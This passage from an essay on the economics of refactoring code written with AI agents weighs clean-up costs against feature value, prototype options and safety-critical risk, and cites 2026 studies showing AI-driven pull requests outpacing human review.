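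The worst code may not get this discount: it has the most to gain from a clean-up, but may also be the most expensive to clean. Hagatulah and colleagues calculated that their agent, when guided by CodeScene's tool, used 268,000 to 470,000 tokens for each contest program it improved without breaking. At $3 per million tokens, that's about $0.80 to $1.40 for a short program. But the agent broke badly degraded programs more often, so they suggest leaving healthier files to agents and having people supervise the rest.

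Asking for tidy code in the first place may be cheaper still. In SlopCodeBench, doing so added 11% to GPT-5.5's cost. At that rate, a $12 task would cost an extra $1.32, which a 7.1% token saving would recover after two later changes. But GPT-5.5 also failed more often when asked for tidy code, and one additional failure could easily cost more than $1.32.

A team also has to decide which files to clean up, because many will hardly ever change again. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues suggest checking the CodeHealth of every file that a change touches, and blocking the change if it lowers a file's score or leaves the score below an agreed target. The team then spends money mainly on files that people are working on. But other parts of the codebase can stay in a bad state for years, and new code still has to work with them. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also recommend keeping a clean-up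 separate from the feature that prompted it, so that the team can undo one without losing the other.

### Features have value, and delay has a cost

The model so far omits the value of the change itself. Suppose the shop plans a new delivery offer that should earn $5,000 a week, and cleaning up the code first would delay it by a week. Including the lost earnings, the clean-up then costs $5,500, and the shop would need 314 changes instead of 29 to recover that. It would do better to add the offer to the ugly code and release it.

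The shop can still clean up the code the following week, when the price is back to about $500. The earnings from the offer are a good reason to wait, but they don't make later changes to the code any cheaper. The risk is that new urgent features will keep delaying the clean-up.

Messy code can itself delay valuable features. *A Preliminary Model for Managing Technical Debt in an Agile Environment* (2026) describes this with a formula for how much work a team completes in each planning period, which in simplified form is

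*V* = *V*₀ / (1 + *γD*).

Here *V*₀ is the amount of work the team would complete without technical debt, *D* is the amount of debt, and *γ* is how strongly debt slows the team down. Suppose a team could complete 20 changes a fortnight without debt. If *γD* is 0.25, it completes 16. If it then removes half the debt, it completes 17.8.

The value of those two changes depends on which features are waiting to be built. If the next ones would each earn $1,000, paying off the debt brings in nearly $1,800 a fortnight, but it brings in nothing if no useful features are waiting. Readability is therefore worth most to a team with more good ideas than time to build them, which is also the team most tempted to put off a clean-up. *γ* may be small for a team whose agents do nearly all the work, though the experiments on agents haven't measured it over years of development.

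### Prototypes, personal tools and systems that last

A prototype may never need a second version. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, compare quick, messy code to a financial option, because the owner pays to clean it up only if the idea succeeds. If it fails, the owner throws the code away along with the debt. Ignoring the delay between building the prototype and learning the result, the quick version is the better choice if

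*C*ᵣ − *C*ₛ > *pD* + (1 − *p*)*S*.

In this formula, *C*ᵣ is the cost of a robust version, *C*ₛ the cost of a quick one, *p* the chance that the idea succeeds, and *D* the cost of later bringing the quick version up to standard. *S* is how much more the owner could salvage from the robust version if the idea fails.

For example, the shop might test same-day delivery with a $1,000 prototype or a $3,000 robust version. If the test succeeded, bringing the prototype up to standard would cost $4,000. If it failed, the robust version would leave $500 more in reusable parts. With a 30% chance of success, the expected benefit of the robust version is $1,550, which is less than the extra $2,000 it costs, so the prototype is the better choice. With a 60% chance, the expected benefit is $2,600, and the shop should build the robust version. The two options break even at about a 43% chance of success.

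The salvage term matters because a failed idea often leads to a similar one. If the shop drops same-day delivery and tries evening delivery, it may want to reuse much of the code.

Some shortcuts cost money even if the idea fails. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call these toxic and give examples such as security holes and databases without backups. Hard-to-read code usually doesn't belong in this group, since a badly named variable does no harm once the program is gone. It can become toxic if it hides a security hole that a reviewer would otherwise have noticed. Their paper is theoretical and contains no data, but it makes the testable prediction that teams will do most of their refactoring when a product proves successful.

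Personal tools are a simpler case. A script that renames one person's holiday photos will change a few times at most, and a mistake does little harm if there is a backup. Even a $110 clean-up would probably never pay for itself.

In safety-critical software, *L* alone can be large enough to justify paying for readable code. For example, a serious error in a hospital program that calculates drug doses might cost $10 million. If clearer code lowers the chance of such an error by 1 in 10,000 per change, it saves an average of $1,000 per change. A $500 clean-up is then worthwhile even if the program changes only once more. Inspectors and investigators may also have to read the program when nobody is changing it, so *N* should include those occasions.

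The hardest programs to judge are ordinary business systems, because nobody knows how long they will last. The shop's delivery code might have started as a weekend project and still be running ten years later. When the idea is doubtful, it is sensible to write a quick version first and clean it up once customers depend on it and developers can see from the first few changes which parts keep changing.

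### Twice as many pull requests

Evidence from companies can show whether human time is the bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, average pull requests per developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and could attribute a factor of about 1.5 to the tools. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at the same time, and may or may not be due to AI.

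Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But it is weak evidence about readability, because teams usually keep a change that works, even if it is hard to read. As He and colleagues point out, their measures don't cover defects or maintainability. The study ended in April 2026, so hard-to-read code also had little time to slow down later work.

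Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Readability could be part of the reason, since old code may be harder for agents and people to work with. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the researchers didn't measure how readable either group was.

In April 2026, the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, or roughly $19 per pull request, which is not far from the $12 assumed above. If cleaner code cut that spending by 7.1%, the company would save $61 per developer a month, the cost of about 36 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour.

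### More code, but not many more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

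Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which the code that reaches each stage of development has to be combined with human work, such as review. They estimate that code is a poor substitute for that work. In a simplified version, if code and human work start out equally important at one stage, output grows by a factor of

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*B*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the growth in code and *B* the growth in what people get done. With 2.8 times as much code and no change in human work, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%. But if people also got through 10% more work, 2.8 times as much code would raise output by 36%.

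This suggests that anything that speeds up the human part of the work is now worth more. Readable code could do that if people spend the time reading code. It would help much less if they spend it deciding what to build, testing with customers or waiting for approval. The study can't separate these activities. It also didn't measure readability, and it measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

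The same researchers looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in their total use. A growing share of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Many of these apps will probably never need enough changes to justify cleaning up their code.

An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of reviewing people have to do. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after GitHub projects adopted Copilot's reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each.

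A team can also save human time by not reading the code, as the company that He and colleagues studied increasingly did. If reviewers read closely enough for the clean-up to save them ten minutes in only 21% of pull requests, the average saving falls to about two minutes, and the $500 clean-up needs 115 changes to pay for itself instead of 29. Readable code then looks like a worse investment. But not reading the code may also raise *q*, which would offset part of the time saved, because nobody would notice when a change that passes its tests charges customers the wrong price.
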